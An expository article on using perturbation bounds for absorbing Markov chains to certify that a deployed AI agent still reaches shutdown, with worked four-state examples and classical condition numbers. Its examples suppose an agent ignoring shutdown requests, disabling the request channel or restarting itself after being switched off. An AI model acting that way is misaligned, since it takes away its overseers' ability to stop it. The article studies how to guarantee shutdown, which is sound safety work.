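# Perturbation bounds on absorption probabilities as tools for shutdown guarantees

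## Shutdown as an absorbing state of a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random process that moves between states in separate steps, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Some chains have absorbing states, which the process can enter but never leave. The probability that the process ends up in a particular absorbing state is called an absorption probability. A perturbation bound limits how much a quantity such as an absorption probability can change when the chain's transition probabilities change by at most a given amount.

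In a standard classroom example, found in LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains*, a man wanders along four blocks between his home and a bar. At each of the three corners between them, he is equally likely to walk toward home or toward the bar, and he stays at whichever end he reaches first. From the corner nearest home, he ends up at home with probability 3/4 and in the bar with probability 1/4. Demographers use the same mathematics with death as the absorbing state, and software engineers use it with a program's success and failure as the absorbing states.

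In AI safety, the absorbing state of interest is shutdown. Developers test an agent in one setting and deploy it in another that is never quite the same. Suppose that in testing the agent ends up switched off, as it should, in all but one run in a thousand. A perturbation bound might then give an upper limit on how much that failure rate can rise after deployment.

### From an agent to a chain

The usual mathematical model of an agent is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each transition. The agent is represented by a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

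Once the policy is fixed, the actions can be averaged out. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that this action leads to state s′. The probability of moving from s to s′ is then

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a).

The numbers P(s, s′) form the transition matrix of a Markov chain. The matrix depends only on what the agent does and how the environment responds, and a change in either one changes the matrix. Rewards may explain why the agent has its policy, but they do not appear in the matrix.

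Shutdown is modelled as a set of states that the chain cannot leave once it enters. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, call these "safe states" and let the modeller choose them. The set may contain every state in which the agent has turned itself off or handed control to humans for the rest of the run, or only those in which the agent shut down within five minutes of deployment. They focus on shutdown because an agent that cannot act has no power, so on nearly any definition an agent that seeks power will avoid being switched off. An agent that does not resist shutdown can still do damage, but people can stop it once they notice.

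The theory of such chains goes back to *Finite Markov Chains* (Kemeny and Snell, 1976), a textbook first published in 1960. It divides the states of any finite chain into transient sets, which the process never re-enters after leaving, and ergodic sets, which it never leaves after entering. An absorbing state is an ergodic set with one member. Kemeny and Snell also point out that if the question is only which ergodic set the process enters, each set can be treated as a single absorbing state. For example, an agent that cycles forever among fifty configurations of a server nobody can reach can be treated as being in one state for this purpose.

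For shutdown it helps to sort the states a little differently:

- The shutdown state is the state, or set of states, that counts as the agent being off and that the chain never leaves.
- A trap state is a state outside the shutdown set from which shutdown can never be reached.
- The working states are all the others: the agent is running, and shutdown is still possible.

The shutdown probability h is the probability that the chain ever reaches the shutdown state from a given starting state. The failure probability is f = 1 − h.

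### A four-state example

The smallest chain that shows the relevant behaviour has four states. In W the agent is working, and in R someone has requested shutdown. The other two are the shutdown state, Off, and a trap state, Trap. Each row of the table gives the probabilities for the next step.

| From | to W | to R | to Off | to Trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0.02 | 0 | 0.979 | 0.001 |
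| Off | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The numbers are invented. While the agent works, a shutdown request arrives with probability 0.01 at each step, whatever the agent does, so row W describes the environment. Row R can be read as the agent's policy. After a request, the agent complies with probability 0.979, goes back to work with probability 0.02, and does something irreversible, such as disabling the request channel, with probability 0.001.

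Everything that follows comes from two pieces of this table. The matrix Q holds the transitions among working states, and the vector r holds the one-step probability of shutdown from each working state. With the states in the order W, R:

Q = [[0.99, 0.01], [0.02, 0]], r = (0, 0.979).

### The fundamental matrix and the shutdown probability

Entry (i, j) of the matrix power Qⁿ is the probability that a chain started in working state i is in working state j after n steps. These probabilities tend to zero as n grows, because every working state has some path out. In the example, an agent in W leaves the working states within two steps with probability 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098, and an agent in R is more likely to. So from either state, the probability that the agent is still in a working state two steps later is at most 0.9902. After 2k steps it is at most 0.9902ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows.

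Adding up the powers gives the expected number of visits to each working state, with the starting position counted as a visit. The sum has a closed form. Multiplying I + Q + Q² + … + Qⁿ by I − Q leaves I − Qⁿ⁺¹, where I is the identity matrix, and the last term vanishes as n grows. So

N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹.

Kemeny and Snell named N the fundamental matrix. (The name has a second use: Xia and Glynn (2016), in *A Generalized Fundamental Matrix for Computing Fundamental Quantities of Markov Systems*, apply it to a different inverse, which belongs to chains without absorbing states.) For the example,

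N = [[102.04, 1.02], [2.04, 1.02]].

On average, an agent that starts in W spends 102.04 steps there and visits R 1.02 times. The extra 0.02 visits occur because the agent sometimes ignores a request and someone has to repeat it.

Each row sum of N gives the expected run length τ, the mean number of steps in working states, from that row's starting state. It is 103.06 from W and 3.06 from R. Run lengths vary widely, and the variance formula in Kemeny and Snell gives a standard deviation of about 102 steps for a run from W, almost as large as the mean.

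The shutdown probability follows from looking one step ahead. From working state i, the chain either shuts down at once, with probability rᵢ, or moves to another working state j, with probability Qᵢⱼ, and has probability hⱼ of shutting down from there. If it falls into a trap it contributes nothing. Hence

hᵢ = rᵢ + Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ hⱼ, or in matrix form h = r + Qh.

Moving Qh to the left gives (I − Q)h = r, and multiplying by N gives

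h = N r.

The formula also makes sense term by term. Entry i of N r adds up, over all working states, the expected number of visits to that state times the probability that a visit ends in shutdown. Only R leads directly to Off in the example, so from W

h = 1.0204 × 0.979 = 0.99898 and f = 0.00102.

About one run in 980 ends in the trap. The probability is the same starting from R, because every run from W eventually reaches R. Replacing r with the one-step probabilities of falling into the trap gives f directly: 1.0204 × 0.001 = 0.00102.

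The entries of h are the probabilities of eventual shutdown, however long it takes. The probabilities of shutdown within d steps are the entries of (I − Q^d) N r, which approaches h as d grows. In the example, an agent starting in W has only about a 0.62 probability of being off within 100 steps.

### Measuring a change

A perturbation bound compares a nominal chain, which was analysed or tested, with the perturbed chain that results from changing it. This requires a distance between two rows of probabilities. The most convenient is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For distributions over finitely many states, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability for each state.

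Suppose that after deployment the agent in the example has a 0.978 probability of complying with a request, instead of 0.979, and a 0.002 probability of falling into the trap, instead of 0.001. The total variation distance between the old row and the new one is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, which is 0.001. The row change δ is the largest such distance over all matching rows of the two matrices. Only row R has changed, so δ = 0.001. Some papers omit the half, which doubles the figure, so bounds from different papers may need converting before they can be compared.

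The relative change can be large even when δ is small. Here the probability of entering the trap at a given request has doubled.

### The guarantee argument

Gunter and colleagues ask whether an agent known to be safe in one setting is also safe in a similar one. More generally, they ask whether a decision process paired with a policy is safe if it resembles another such pair that is safe. The answer depends on what "safe" and "similar" mean. For language models and other agents with a fixed policy, they measure safety as the probability of reaching the safe states. Given an agent that reaches shutdown with probability above 1 − ε, they ask for what ε′ it still does so with probability above 1 − ε′ after the transition probabilities change slightly. They prove that safety is stable under small changes in some cases but not in others.

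Anyone who wants to turn such a result into a guarantee about a real agent has to argue roughly as follows.

1. The Markov chain models the system.
2. The shutdown probability of the nominal chain is known.
3. The change from the nominal chain to the perturbed chain is at most a known size.
4. For a change of that size, the bound on the loss of shutdown probability is small enough.
5. Reaching the shutdown state is what safety requires.

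If all five premises hold, the deployed agent is as safe as required. The argument is valid, so any doubt must be about the premises. The sections below examine each premise, of which only the fourth can be settled by mathematics alone.

For the chain to model the system, the policy must be fixed and the number of states finite. Gunter and colleagues add a third condition, that the agent can fully observe its environment, and they think all three are less restrictive than they look. If an agent learns while it runs, one can count its memory as part of the state, so that the policy is again a fixed function of the state. For a language model, they take the state to be the model's internal representation of its input, together with facts about the world that the model cannot observe, and the actions to be the tokens it emits. If an agent has incomplete information, its beliefs can serve as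 the states, rounded so that their number stays finite. Each of these approaches increases the number of states. A single 16-bit parameter that can still change during deployment multiplies that number by 65,536.

A more modest approach groups an agent's behaviour into a few states and estimates the transition probabilities from records of its runs. *ProbGuard* (2025), a system for monitoring agents while they run, estimates them by counting. In its example of a household robot, 31 of 184 recorded transitions out of the state "in the kitchen, stove off" led to "stove on", so the estimated probability is 16.85%. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) treats a loop between a language model and a formal verifier as an absorbing chain that ends in the state "Verified". *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a chain with two absorbing states, success and failure, to records of language-model agents. It computes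 the probability of eventual success by the formula derived above, with exits to success in place of exits to shutdown.

That last paper is also the most careful about checking whether a Markov chain fits. It tests whether the next state depends only on the present state or also on the previous one. In 15 sets of artificial records with this extra memory built in, a check on completion times alone failed to detect it, while a direct comparison of the two kinds of model rejected the simple chain all 15 times. So a chain can reproduce how long an agent's successful runs take and still be the wrong model of the agent. The evidence for the method comes from controlled, simulated records, so it remains open how well these chains fit real agents.

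How accurately we know the nominal shutdown probability depends partly on sample size. Gunter and colleagues propose running the agent many times in a sandbox and counting how often it shuts down. But at a failure probability of 0.00102, a hundred test runs would show no failures about 90% of the time. The size of the change is harder to establish because it concerns a setting in which the agent has not yet run.

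Unlike the other premises, the premise about what safety requires cannot be tested by measuring the chain. An agent that resists shutdown for a while and gives in later still counts towards h.

Suppose a developer requires a shutdown probability of at least 0.99 after deployment. In the example the nominal value is 0.99898, so it can fall by at most 0.00898. Most perturbation bounds have the form |h′ − h| ≤ κδ, where h′ is the shutdown probability of the perturbed chain and κ is a multiplier computed from the nominal one. If δ may be as large as 0.001, the bound guarantees the required probability only when κ is at most 8.98.

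## How a change in transitions moves the shutdown probability

The expected run length τ can serve as the multiplier κ. If no row of the transition matrix changes by more than δ, the shutdown probability falls by at most δτ, however large δ is. In the four-state example, τ is 103.06 from W, far above the developer's limit of 8.98. The bound follows from an exact formula for the change, which also shows when the actual fall is much smaller than the bound.

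### An exact formula

Let P be the transition matrix of the nominal chain, P′ that of the perturbed chain, and E = P′ − P. Every row of P and P′ sums to 1, so every row of E sums to 0.

Let h′ₛ be the probability that the perturbed chain reaches shutdown from state s, for every state s. It equals 1 in the shutdown state. It may be above 0 in a trap state of the nominal chain, because the change may have created a path from there to shutdown. The vector h′_B contains the values of h′ₛ for these trap states, and the matrix P_B contains the nominal one-step probabilities from working states to trap states.

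Looking one step ahead in the perturbed chain from a working state i gives

h′ᵢ = Σₛ P′(i, s) h′ₛ = Σₛ P(i, s) h′ₛ + Σₛ E(i, s) h′ₛ.

Now split the sum with P in it by destination. Steps to working states contribute Qh′, steps to shutdown contribute r, and steps to traps contribute P_B h′_B. So, on the working states,

h′ = Qh′ + r + P_B h′_B + E h′.

The nominal chain satisfies h = Qh + r. Subtracting that leaves

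h′ − h = Q(h′ − h) + P_B h′_B + E h′.

Moving the Q term to the left and multiplying by N = (I − Q)⁻¹ gives

h′ − h = N(E h′ + P_B h′_B).

The sum in E h′ runs over all states, including the shutdown state and the traps. The derivation is exact, and N depends only on the nominal chain. Because it doesn't require inverting I − Q′, the derivation holds even if the change turns working states into traps. It also covers a state that exists only after deployment if the modeller includes that state in the nominal chain as a trap that no transition leads to.

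Let δᵢ be the total variation distance between the old and new versions of row i. The change moves probability δᵢ from some destinations to others. Entry i of E h′ is therefore δᵢ(gᵢ − ℓᵢ), where gᵢ is the average of h′ over the destinations that gain probability and ℓᵢ is its average over those that lose it, with each destination weighted by how much it gains or loses. Leaving aside traps that open, changing row i alone moves the shutdown probability by the expected number of visits to state i times δᵢ(gᵢ − ℓᵢ).

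Each line of the following table describes a change to the four-state example that moves 0.001 of probability from one destination to another in a single row of the transition matrix. The chain starts at W, where h = 0.99898.

| Row changed | Probability moves | Expected visits | Difference in h′ | Loss of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | from R to Trap | 102.04 | 0.9969 | 0.1017 |
| W | from W to Trap | 102.04 | 0.9065 | 0.0925 |
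| W | from R to W | 102.04 | 0 | 0 |
| R | from Off to Trap | 1.02 | 1 | 0.00102 |
| R | from Off to W | 1.02 | 0.00102 | 0.00000104 |

All five changes have δ = 0.001, but their effects on h range from 0 to about 0.1. A leak from W to Trap lowers h from 0.999 to 0.906 if the probability comes from W's self-loop, because the agent faces that leak about a hundred times in a run. The same leak at R lowers h by a hundredth as much, since the agent passes through R about once. Making requests rarer has no effect on h, since h is the same from W as from R. If the agent returns to work slightly more often instead of complying, h falls by only about one in a million, because someone will ask again.

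### A bound on the fall

In row i, the entries of E that are positive add up to δᵢ, and the negative ones add up to −δᵢ. Every h′ₛ lies between 0 and 1. The positive entries therefore contribute at least 0 to E h′, and the negative ones at least −δᵢ. The term P_B h′_B is never negative. So, for a run that starts in state i,

hᵢ − h′ᵢ ≤ Σⱼ Nᵢⱼ δⱼ ≤ δ τᵢ.

The middle expression multiplies each working state's expected visits by its row change and sums the results. The last expression replaces every δⱼ with the largest, δ, leaving a sum of expected visits that equals the expected run length.

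This bound can also be derived without matrices. Suppose the two chains start in the same state and their next steps are drawn jointly so that they agree as often as possible. While both are in state j, they can be made to take the same step with probability 1 − δⱼ. The probability that they separate while the nominal chain is in its working states is at most the sum, over each working state j, of the nominal chain's expected visits to j times δⱼ. If they never separate and the nominal chain reaches shutdown, the perturbed chain reaches it too.

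With the visit counts from W, the example gives

h − h′ ≤ 102.04 δ_W + 1.02 δ_R.

For the leak of 0.001 at W, the bound is 0.102 and the true loss is 0.0925 or 0.1017, depending on where the probability comes from. For the leak at R, the bound is 0.00102, which equals the true loss. The cruder bound δτ is 0.103 in every case, about 100 times the true loss at R, so knowing which rows can change can make the bound much tighter.

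If both rows may change, the bound δτ guarantees the developer's required shutdown probability of 0.99 only when δ is at most 0.0000871. This limit is nearly tight, because moving 0.0000873 from each of the W-to-R and R-to-Off transitions to Trap breaks the requirement. If only row R, the agent's policy, can change, the developer can tolerate a change of 0.0088, about a hundred times as large. The same reasoning gives a bound in terms of action probabilities.

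A deadline limits the multiplier. Suppose safety requires shutdown within d steps. The two chains then have only d steps in which to separate, and the probability of shutdown by the deadline falls by at most δ times the smaller of d and τ. An agent that normally works for a million steps but has to be off within a thousand has a multiplier of at most 1,000. (Its nominal probability of meeting the deadline may of course be low.)

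### Why the fall is bounded and the rise is not

So far the bound limits only how much h can fall. A rise in h is welcome if we want the agent to shut down, but this asymmetry affects which results about Markov chains apply.

The smallest example has two states. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, starts with a chain in which both states are absorbing, then lets the chain leave the first for the second with probability ε at each step. If the second state represents shutdown, a chain that starts in the first state has a shutdown probability of 0 before the change and 1 after it, however small ε is, because the size of ε affects only how long the chain takes to leave.

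The term P_B h′_B accounts for such jumps. A small change can raise h′_B from 0 to 1, and h then rises by as much as the nominal probability of ending in a trap. If the traps stay traps, the term is zero, and h rises or falls by at most the sum of visits times row changes.

A function is lower semicontinuous if, at any given point, a small enough change in its input cannot lower its value by much, though it may raise it abruptly. *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Winkler, Junges and colleagues, 2019) states that the probability of reaching a target has this property in a chain whose transition probabilities depend on parameters. The probability is continuous as long as every transition that can occur keeps a positive probability, and for chains without loops it is continuous everywhere.

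They explain the jumps by pointing out that setting a transition probability to zero can create a new trap, which may lower the probability of reaching the target. The bound on the fall still holds in such cases, but it may guarantee nothing. Suppose a working state's only exit has a tiny probability p, and a change of size p closes it, removing the agent's route to shutdown. The nominal chain spends an average of 1/p steps in that state whenever it gets there. If the run starts there, τ is at least 1/p, so δτ is at least 1 and the bound is uninformative. Lower semicontinuity alone therefore offers little assurance, because how small a change has to be depends on the nominal chain through τ.

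The upward jump is possible because time is unlimited. Within d steps, two chains that start in the same state separate with probability at most dδ, so the probability of reaching shutdown by step d changes by at most dδ. This bound grows with d, so it no longer rules out a jump when d has no limit. *A Proof of the Vieille Result Using a Kind of Discount Factor* (2011) gives the same reason for the discontinuity, and adds that continuity returns when one measures changes in transition probabilities relative to the probabilities themselves.

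The same jump can be harmful if the chain can leave Off. If a deployed system restarts itself from Off with probability ε per step, h does not change, since the run did reach Off, but the probability that the agent stays off forever drops from nearly 1 to 0. No bound in terms of ε can rule out this drop. Either the assumption that the chain never leaves Off must hold exactly, or the requirement must be that the agent stays off for a stated time.

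Programs that compute absorption probabilities often shrink the chain by merging states that behave identically. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* that two such states can behave completely differently after an arbitrarily small change. In their example, one state loops forever, while the other eventually leaves for any ε above zero. Their algorithm merges only states whose behaviour stays similar under small changes. On one benchmark with 111,294 states, ordinary merging left 81 states and their algorithm left 38,770. Merging all the traps is harmless when bounding a fall in h, because the bound ignores any probability that escapes from them, but it is riskier to merge all the off states if the system can restart from some of them.

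### Derivatives

For very small changes, the effect is close to linear, and its slope is the derivative of the absorption probability. To handle several absorbing states at once, let R be the matrix of one-step probabilities from working states to absorbing states, with one column for each absorbing state (R also names a state in the example). Then B = N R holds the absorption probabilities, and its column for shutdown is h.

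Differentiating N(I − Q) = I gives dN (I − Q) = N dQ, and hence dN = N dQ N. Therefore

dB = dN R + N dR = N dQ N R + N dR = N(dR + dQ B).

For changes that leave the absorbing states alone, replacing h′ with h in the exact formula gives a first-order approximation. If a small probability x moves from destination j to destination k in row i, the shutdown probability changes by about x(hₖ − hⱼ) times the expected number of visits to i. The expected visits (from N) and h both come from the nominal chain, so anyone who has computed them can rank possible small changes by their approximate effect.

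When the transition probabilities depend on a few parameters, such as the request rate or the chance that the agent ignores a request, it is convenient to stack the columns of each matrix into one long vector, written vec. The formula becomes

d vec B = (I ⊗ N) d vec R + (Bᵀ ⊗ N) d vec Q,

where Bᵀ is the transpose of B and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the left-hand matrix by that entry times the whole right-hand matrix. Multiplying by the derivatives of vec R and vec Q with respect to the parameters then gives the sensitivity of every absorption probability to every parameter in one calculation.

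Su and Rosenblum (2013), in *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems*, derive the same first-order formula and turn it into a multiplier on the size of the perturbation. For a single changed row, the multiplier is half the difference between the largest and smallest components of the derivative. If the perturbation is measured in total variation distance, the multiplier is the full difference.

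One of their tests concerns the probability that a frog hopping among four rocks reaches the fourth without landing on the third. The fourth rock represents Off and the third represents Trap. The nominal probability is 0.5. They then change the transition probabilities from the first rock by a total variation distance of 0.002, which the multiplier says can change the answer by at most 0.00125. Moving 0.002 from the third rock to the fourth raises the answer by exactly 0.00125. Taking 0.001 from each of the first two rocks and adding 0.001 to each of the last two leaves it at 0.5, because the first two rocks each have a shutdown probability of 0.5 and the last two average 0.5.

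A derivative gives only an estimate, though, and the true change can be larger or smaller. For the leak from W's self-loop to Trap, the linear estimate of the loss is 0.1019, while the true loss is 0.0925. Su and Rosenblum found a case where the estimate was too low, in a protocol by which a new device chooses a network address and sends up to four messages to check that nobody else is using it. When they lowered the probability of getting a reply to each message from 0.75 to 0.747, the probability of avoiding a clash fell by 0.000048, but they had estimated a fall of 0.000047. The difference is trivial, but it shows that the estimate cannot serve as the fourth premise of a guarantee argument, which needs an upper limit. The exact formula and the bound δτ are valid for changes of any size.

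### Where the bound is nearly tight

Consider a chain with one working state. At each step it shuts down with probability p and otherwise carries on. It always shuts down in the end, so h = 1, and its expected run length is 1/p. Now let it leak: with probability δ, taken from the probability of carrying on, it falls into a trap. Of the steps that end the run, a fraction p/(p + δ) end in shutdown, so the loss is

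δ/(p + δ),

while the bound is δ/p. With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the loss is 0.091 and the bound 0.1. The two are close whenever δ is much smaller than p. When δ equals p, the loss is one half and the bound is 1, which tells us nothing.

The same expression appears in an example from Fatmi and colleagues, where the side-by-side argument for δτ can be worked out exactly. A fair coin and a coin that lands tails with probability 0.5 + ε are each tossed until they show tails. If the tosses are paired so that the coins match for as long as possible, then in each round both stop with probability 0.5, both continue with probability 0.5 − ε, and the biased coin alone stops with probability ε. The coins therefore stop in different rounds with probability ε/(0.5 + ε), which is at most 2ε, the row change multiplied by the fair coin's expected run of two tosses.

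The leak example extends to other chains. Suppose that every working state in a chain sends a fraction δ of its probability to a trap at each step. A run that would have reached shutdown after T steps now does so with probability (1 − δ)ᵀ, which is about 1 − δT for small δ. Averaged over runs, the loss in shutdown probability is about δτ, provided that nearly all runs end in shutdown and the failing ones contribute little to the mean run length. Chains that meet these conditions are the ones a developer would want to certify. So the better an agent does in testing, the less room there is to improve on τ as a multiplier, unless one can rule out leaks of this kind.

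### Where it is loose

The bound assumes that every unit of probability moves from a state where shutdown is certain to one where it is impossible, but many changes do not move probability this way.

Chatterjee gives the example of a walk on 2n + 1 states in a row. The two end states are absorbing, and from every other state the walk moves one step left or right with equal probability. This is the earlier example of the man between his home and the bar, with more corners. Let the left end be Off and the right end Trap. From the middle, h is one half, and the expected run length is n² steps.

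If the walk has a slight drift, so that each step goes toward Trap with probability 0.5 + ε and toward Off with probability 0.5 − ε, each row changes by ε and the bound on the loss is n²ε. Chatterjee's calculation, with the drift toward the target, gives a change of about nε when ε is small. With n = 50 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.25 and the true loss is about 0.005.

The exact formula explains the missing factor of n. In the nominal walk, h falls in equal steps from 1 at one end to 0 at the other, so the left and right neighbours of any state differ in h by 1/n. The drift shifts ε of probability from one neighbour to the other, so each visit lowers the shutdown probability by about ε/n, and n² visits lower it by about nε.

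Long runs often make h nearly equal across working states in this way. Gouberman, Siegle and Tati (2017), in *Perturbation of CTMC Trapping Probabilities with Application to Model Repair*, study continuous-time chains in which every working state can reach every other. They multiply the rates of all exits to absorbing states by a common factor. As the factor shrinks toward zero, the highest probability of ending in a given absorbing state, over all starting states, never rises, and the lowest never falls. In the limit the two are equal, because the chain spends so long among its working states before leaving that its starting point no longer matters. The common value depends on the share of time the chain spends in each working state and on the exit rates from that state.

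In such a chain, a change that only redistributes probability among working states moves it between states with nearly equal h, so its effect on the shutdown probability can stay moderate even as τ grows without limit. The effect then depends on how far the change shifts the long-run shares of time spent in each working state, which condition numbers for stationary distributions were designed to bound. The effect of a direct leak to a trap is not reduced in this way, because h is 0 in the trap however long the runs are.

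One can also compute the worst case directly instead of relying on a formula. Chen, Feng and colleagues, in *Perturbation Analysis in Verification of Discrete-Time Markov Chains*, imagine an opponent who chooses the most damaging row at each state, within a limit on how far each row may move. This turns the problem into a Markov decision process, which a linear program can solve in polynomial time. The problem becomes much harder if the limit applies to the total change over all rows. An efficient method for that case would also settle the complexity of the square-root-sum problem, which had been an open question since 1976 and was still unresolved when they wrote.

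The method allows only changes that preserve the support, meaning that no transition appears or disappears. In the four-state example with δ = 0.001, the worst possible loss under this restriction is 0.00102, because the agent cannot move directly from W to Trap. If a W-to-Trap transition may appear, the worst loss is 0.1026, just under the bound of 0.1031. The worst loss is therefore about 100 times larger if some action during ordinary work, never seen in testing, could put the agent beyond recall, and mathematics alone cannot establish whether such an action exists.

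### How small the change has to be

Suppose a developer will accept a loss of at most 0.001 in the shutdown probability. For three expected run lengths, the second column of the table gives the largest row change that keeps the bound δτ within this limit. The last two columns give the row changes that would produce a loss of 0.001 in the one-state chain with a leak and in the symmetric walk.

| Expected run length | δ allowed by the bound | Leak that costs 0.001 | Drift that costs 0.001 |
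|---|---|---|---|
| 10² steps | 10⁻⁵ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁴ steps | 10⁻⁷ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁶ steps | 10⁻⁹ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻⁶ |

The bound is nearly tight for the leak. An agent that works for a million steps on average can tolerate a new chance of irreversible failure of about one in a billion per step, and a sharper analysis would not raise that figure. For the drift, the bound is too strict by a factor of 10 at the shortest run length and 1,000 at the longest.

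Redefining a step does not by itself reduce the product δτ. If a step in a language model's run is a reply of 1,000 tokens rather than a single token, the run has a thousandth as many steps, but the transition probabilities for each step can change by up to a thousand times as much. The product falls only if the agent stops sooner, or if there is evidence that the probabilities for most of the thousand tokens cannot change.

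## Classical condition numbers and the group inverse

Most of the literature on perturbed Markov chains concerns irreducible chains, which can get from any state to any other. An irreducible chain with transition matrix P has a unique stationary distribution π, the long-run share of time it spends in each state, which satisfies πP = π. Classical condition numbers limit how far π can move when P changes. An agent that has shut down permanently never returns to work, so its chain is not irreducible, but a simple construction lets the theory apply to it.

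The restart chain modifies the four-state example by returning to W one step after it reaches Off or Trap, which starts a new run of the agent. In the long run, the chain spends 98.06% of its steps in W, 0.98% in R, 0.96% in Off and 0.00098% in Trap.

### An exact formula for the change in π

Let π be the stationary distribution of P, let π′ be that of P′ = P + E, and write A = I − P. Since π′P′ = π′, we have

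π′A = π′E.

To find π′ one would like to multiply both sides by the inverse of A. But the rows of A sum to 0, so A has no inverse. As Kirkland, Neumann and Sze recount in *On Optimal Condition Numbers For Markov Chains* (2008), Schweitzer got round this in 1968 by inverting A + Π, where every row of Π is π. Later authors mostly used the group inverse, written A#. It is the only matrix that satisfies

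AA#A = A, A#AA# = A# and AA# = A#A.

An ordinary inverse, when it exists, meets all three conditions. Some singular matrices have no group inverse, but Campbell and Meyer showed that I − P has one for every finite Markov chain. *An approach to the study of infinite Markov chains* (Rodríguez García, 2025) restates this result. In *The Role of the Group Generalized Inverse*, Meyer (1975) argued that this group inverse contains virtually everything one would want to know about an irreducible chain. Roughly, entry (i, j) of A# is how many more visits the chain makes to state j when it starts in i than its long-run share of time in j would imply.

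For an irreducible chain, AA# = I − Π. Multiplying π′A = π′E by A# therefore gives

π′ − π = π′EA#.

Like the exact formula for the shutdown probability, this holds for changes of any size. The unknown π′ on the right does little harm, because its entries are nonnegative and sum to 1. Row i of E takes probability δᵢ from some states and gives it to others, so entry (i, j) of EA# is at most δᵢ times the gap between the largest and smallest entries in column j of A#. The largest entry in each column is the one on the diagonal. Writing a#ᵢⱼ for the entries of A#, we get

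|π′ⱼ − πⱼ| ≤ δ · maxᵢ (a#ⱼⱼ − a#ᵢⱼ).

### Eight condition numbers

The classical papers measure the change in P by ‖E‖, the largest sum of absolute values in any row of E. This is twice the row change δ, so a bound of κ‖E‖ equals 2κδ.

Schweitzer's number, κ₁, came first. Meyer proposed κ₂ in 1980, using the group inverse A#. Haviv and Van der Heyden (1984) used differences within its columns (κ₃), and Funderlic and Meyer (1986) used its largest entry (κ₄). Seneta, in *Perturbation of the Stationary Distribution Measured by Ergodicity Coefficients* (1988) and a 1991 paper, applied the ergodicity coefficient to P (κ₅) and to A# (κ₆). This coefficient, written e here, is half the largest sum of absolute differences between two rows of a matrix. For a transition matrix, it is the largest total variation distance between the next-step distributions of two states. Ipsen and Meyer (1994), in *Uniform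 Stability of Markov Chains*, used the matrices Aⱼ, obtained by deleting row and column j from A, which lead to κ₇. Cho and Meyer (2000), in *Markov Chain Sensitivity Measured by Mean First Passage Times*, expressed sensitivity through mᵢⱼ, the expected number of steps the chain takes to reach j from i (κ₈). For i = j, this is the mean time to return to j.

Cho and Meyer compared all eight in 2001. The table gives the formula for each and its value for the restart chain. Some bound the sum of the absolute changes in the stationary probabilities, and others bound only the largest single change.

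| Number | Formula | What it limits | Value for the restart chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ₁ | ‖(A + Π)⁻¹‖ | total change | 2.87 |
| κ₂ | ‖A#‖ | total change | 3.83 |
| κ₃ | half the largest value of a#ⱼⱼ − a#ᵢⱼ | largest change | 0.97 |
| κ₄ | largest absolute entry of A# | largest change | 1.91 |
| κ₅ | 1/(1 − e(P)) | total change | 50 |
| κ₆ | e(A#) | total change | 1.96 |
| κ₇ | half the smallest value of ‖Aⱼ⁻¹‖ | largest change | 0.99 |
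| κ₈ | half the largest value of mᵢⱼ/mⱼⱼ, with i ≠ j | largest change | 0.97 |

The smallest is κ₃, which always equals κ₈. Cho and Meyer showed that it never exceeds κ₁, κ₂, κ₄, κ₅ or κ₆, and conjectured the same for κ₇, which Kirkland later proved. Among the numbers that limit the total change, κ₆ is the smallest. Kirkland and colleagues proved that κ₃ and κ₆ are the smallest possible condition numbers of their respective kinds, not just the smallest proposed so far. They consider a change that adds the same vector y to every row of P. Then π′E = y whatever π′ is, so π changes by exactly yA#, and a condition number must be large enough to cover the worst y.

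Some of these worst cases would require negative transition probabilities. Kirkland (2003), in *Conditioning Properties of the Stationary Distribution for a Markov Chain*, therefore considered only changes that leave a valid irreducible chain. For every irreducible chain, some arbitrarily small changes of this kind move a stationary probability by more than half of κ₃‖E‖, so κ₃ overstates the worst case for small changes by less than a factor of two.

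Ipsen and Meyer had already shown that the measures based on inverses are small multiples of one another, so they agree on which chains are sensitive. In the restart chain they range from 0.97 to 3.83. κ₅ is the outlier, and it depends only on one-step transition probabilities. A step from R and a step from W nearly always lead to different states, so e(P) is 0.98 and κ₅ is 50, even though the difference disappears as soon as the chain returns to W.

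### Reading sensitivity from passage times

The equality of κ₃ and κ₈ rests on the identity

a#ⱼⱼ − a#ᵢⱼ = πⱼmᵢⱼ = mᵢⱼ/mⱼⱼ,

where the second step uses the fact that the mean return time mⱼⱼ is 1/πⱼ. A stationary distribution is therefore sensitive when some state takes much longer to reach from elsewhere than to return to. This happens, for example, when a chain has two groups of states and seldom crosses between them. It returns quickly to a state within its current group but takes a long time to reach one in the other.

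In the restart chain, reaching W from R takes 1.98 steps on average, and the mean return time to W is 1.02 steps. Half their ratio is 0.97, and no other state has a larger ratio, so the condition number is 0.97. Cho and Meyer remarked that a chain cannot be unduly sensitive if it has a dominant central state closely connected to all the others, and W is such a state.

Abbas, Berkhout and Heidergott (2016), in *A Critical Account of Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chains*, examined how the bounds behave as chains grow. In one example, a ring of n states, the chain moves to each neighbour with probability b and otherwise stays put. For large n, κ₃ is about n/(16b). With b = 1/2, that is 12.5 for 100 states and 125 for 1,000. On the larger ring, a row change of 0.004 makes the bound 2κδ equal to 1, which is uninformative. In another example, a star, every outer state connects only to the centre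 and to itself. If the chain stays in an outer state with probability γ at each step, κ₃ is 1/(2(1 − γ)), however many outer states there are.

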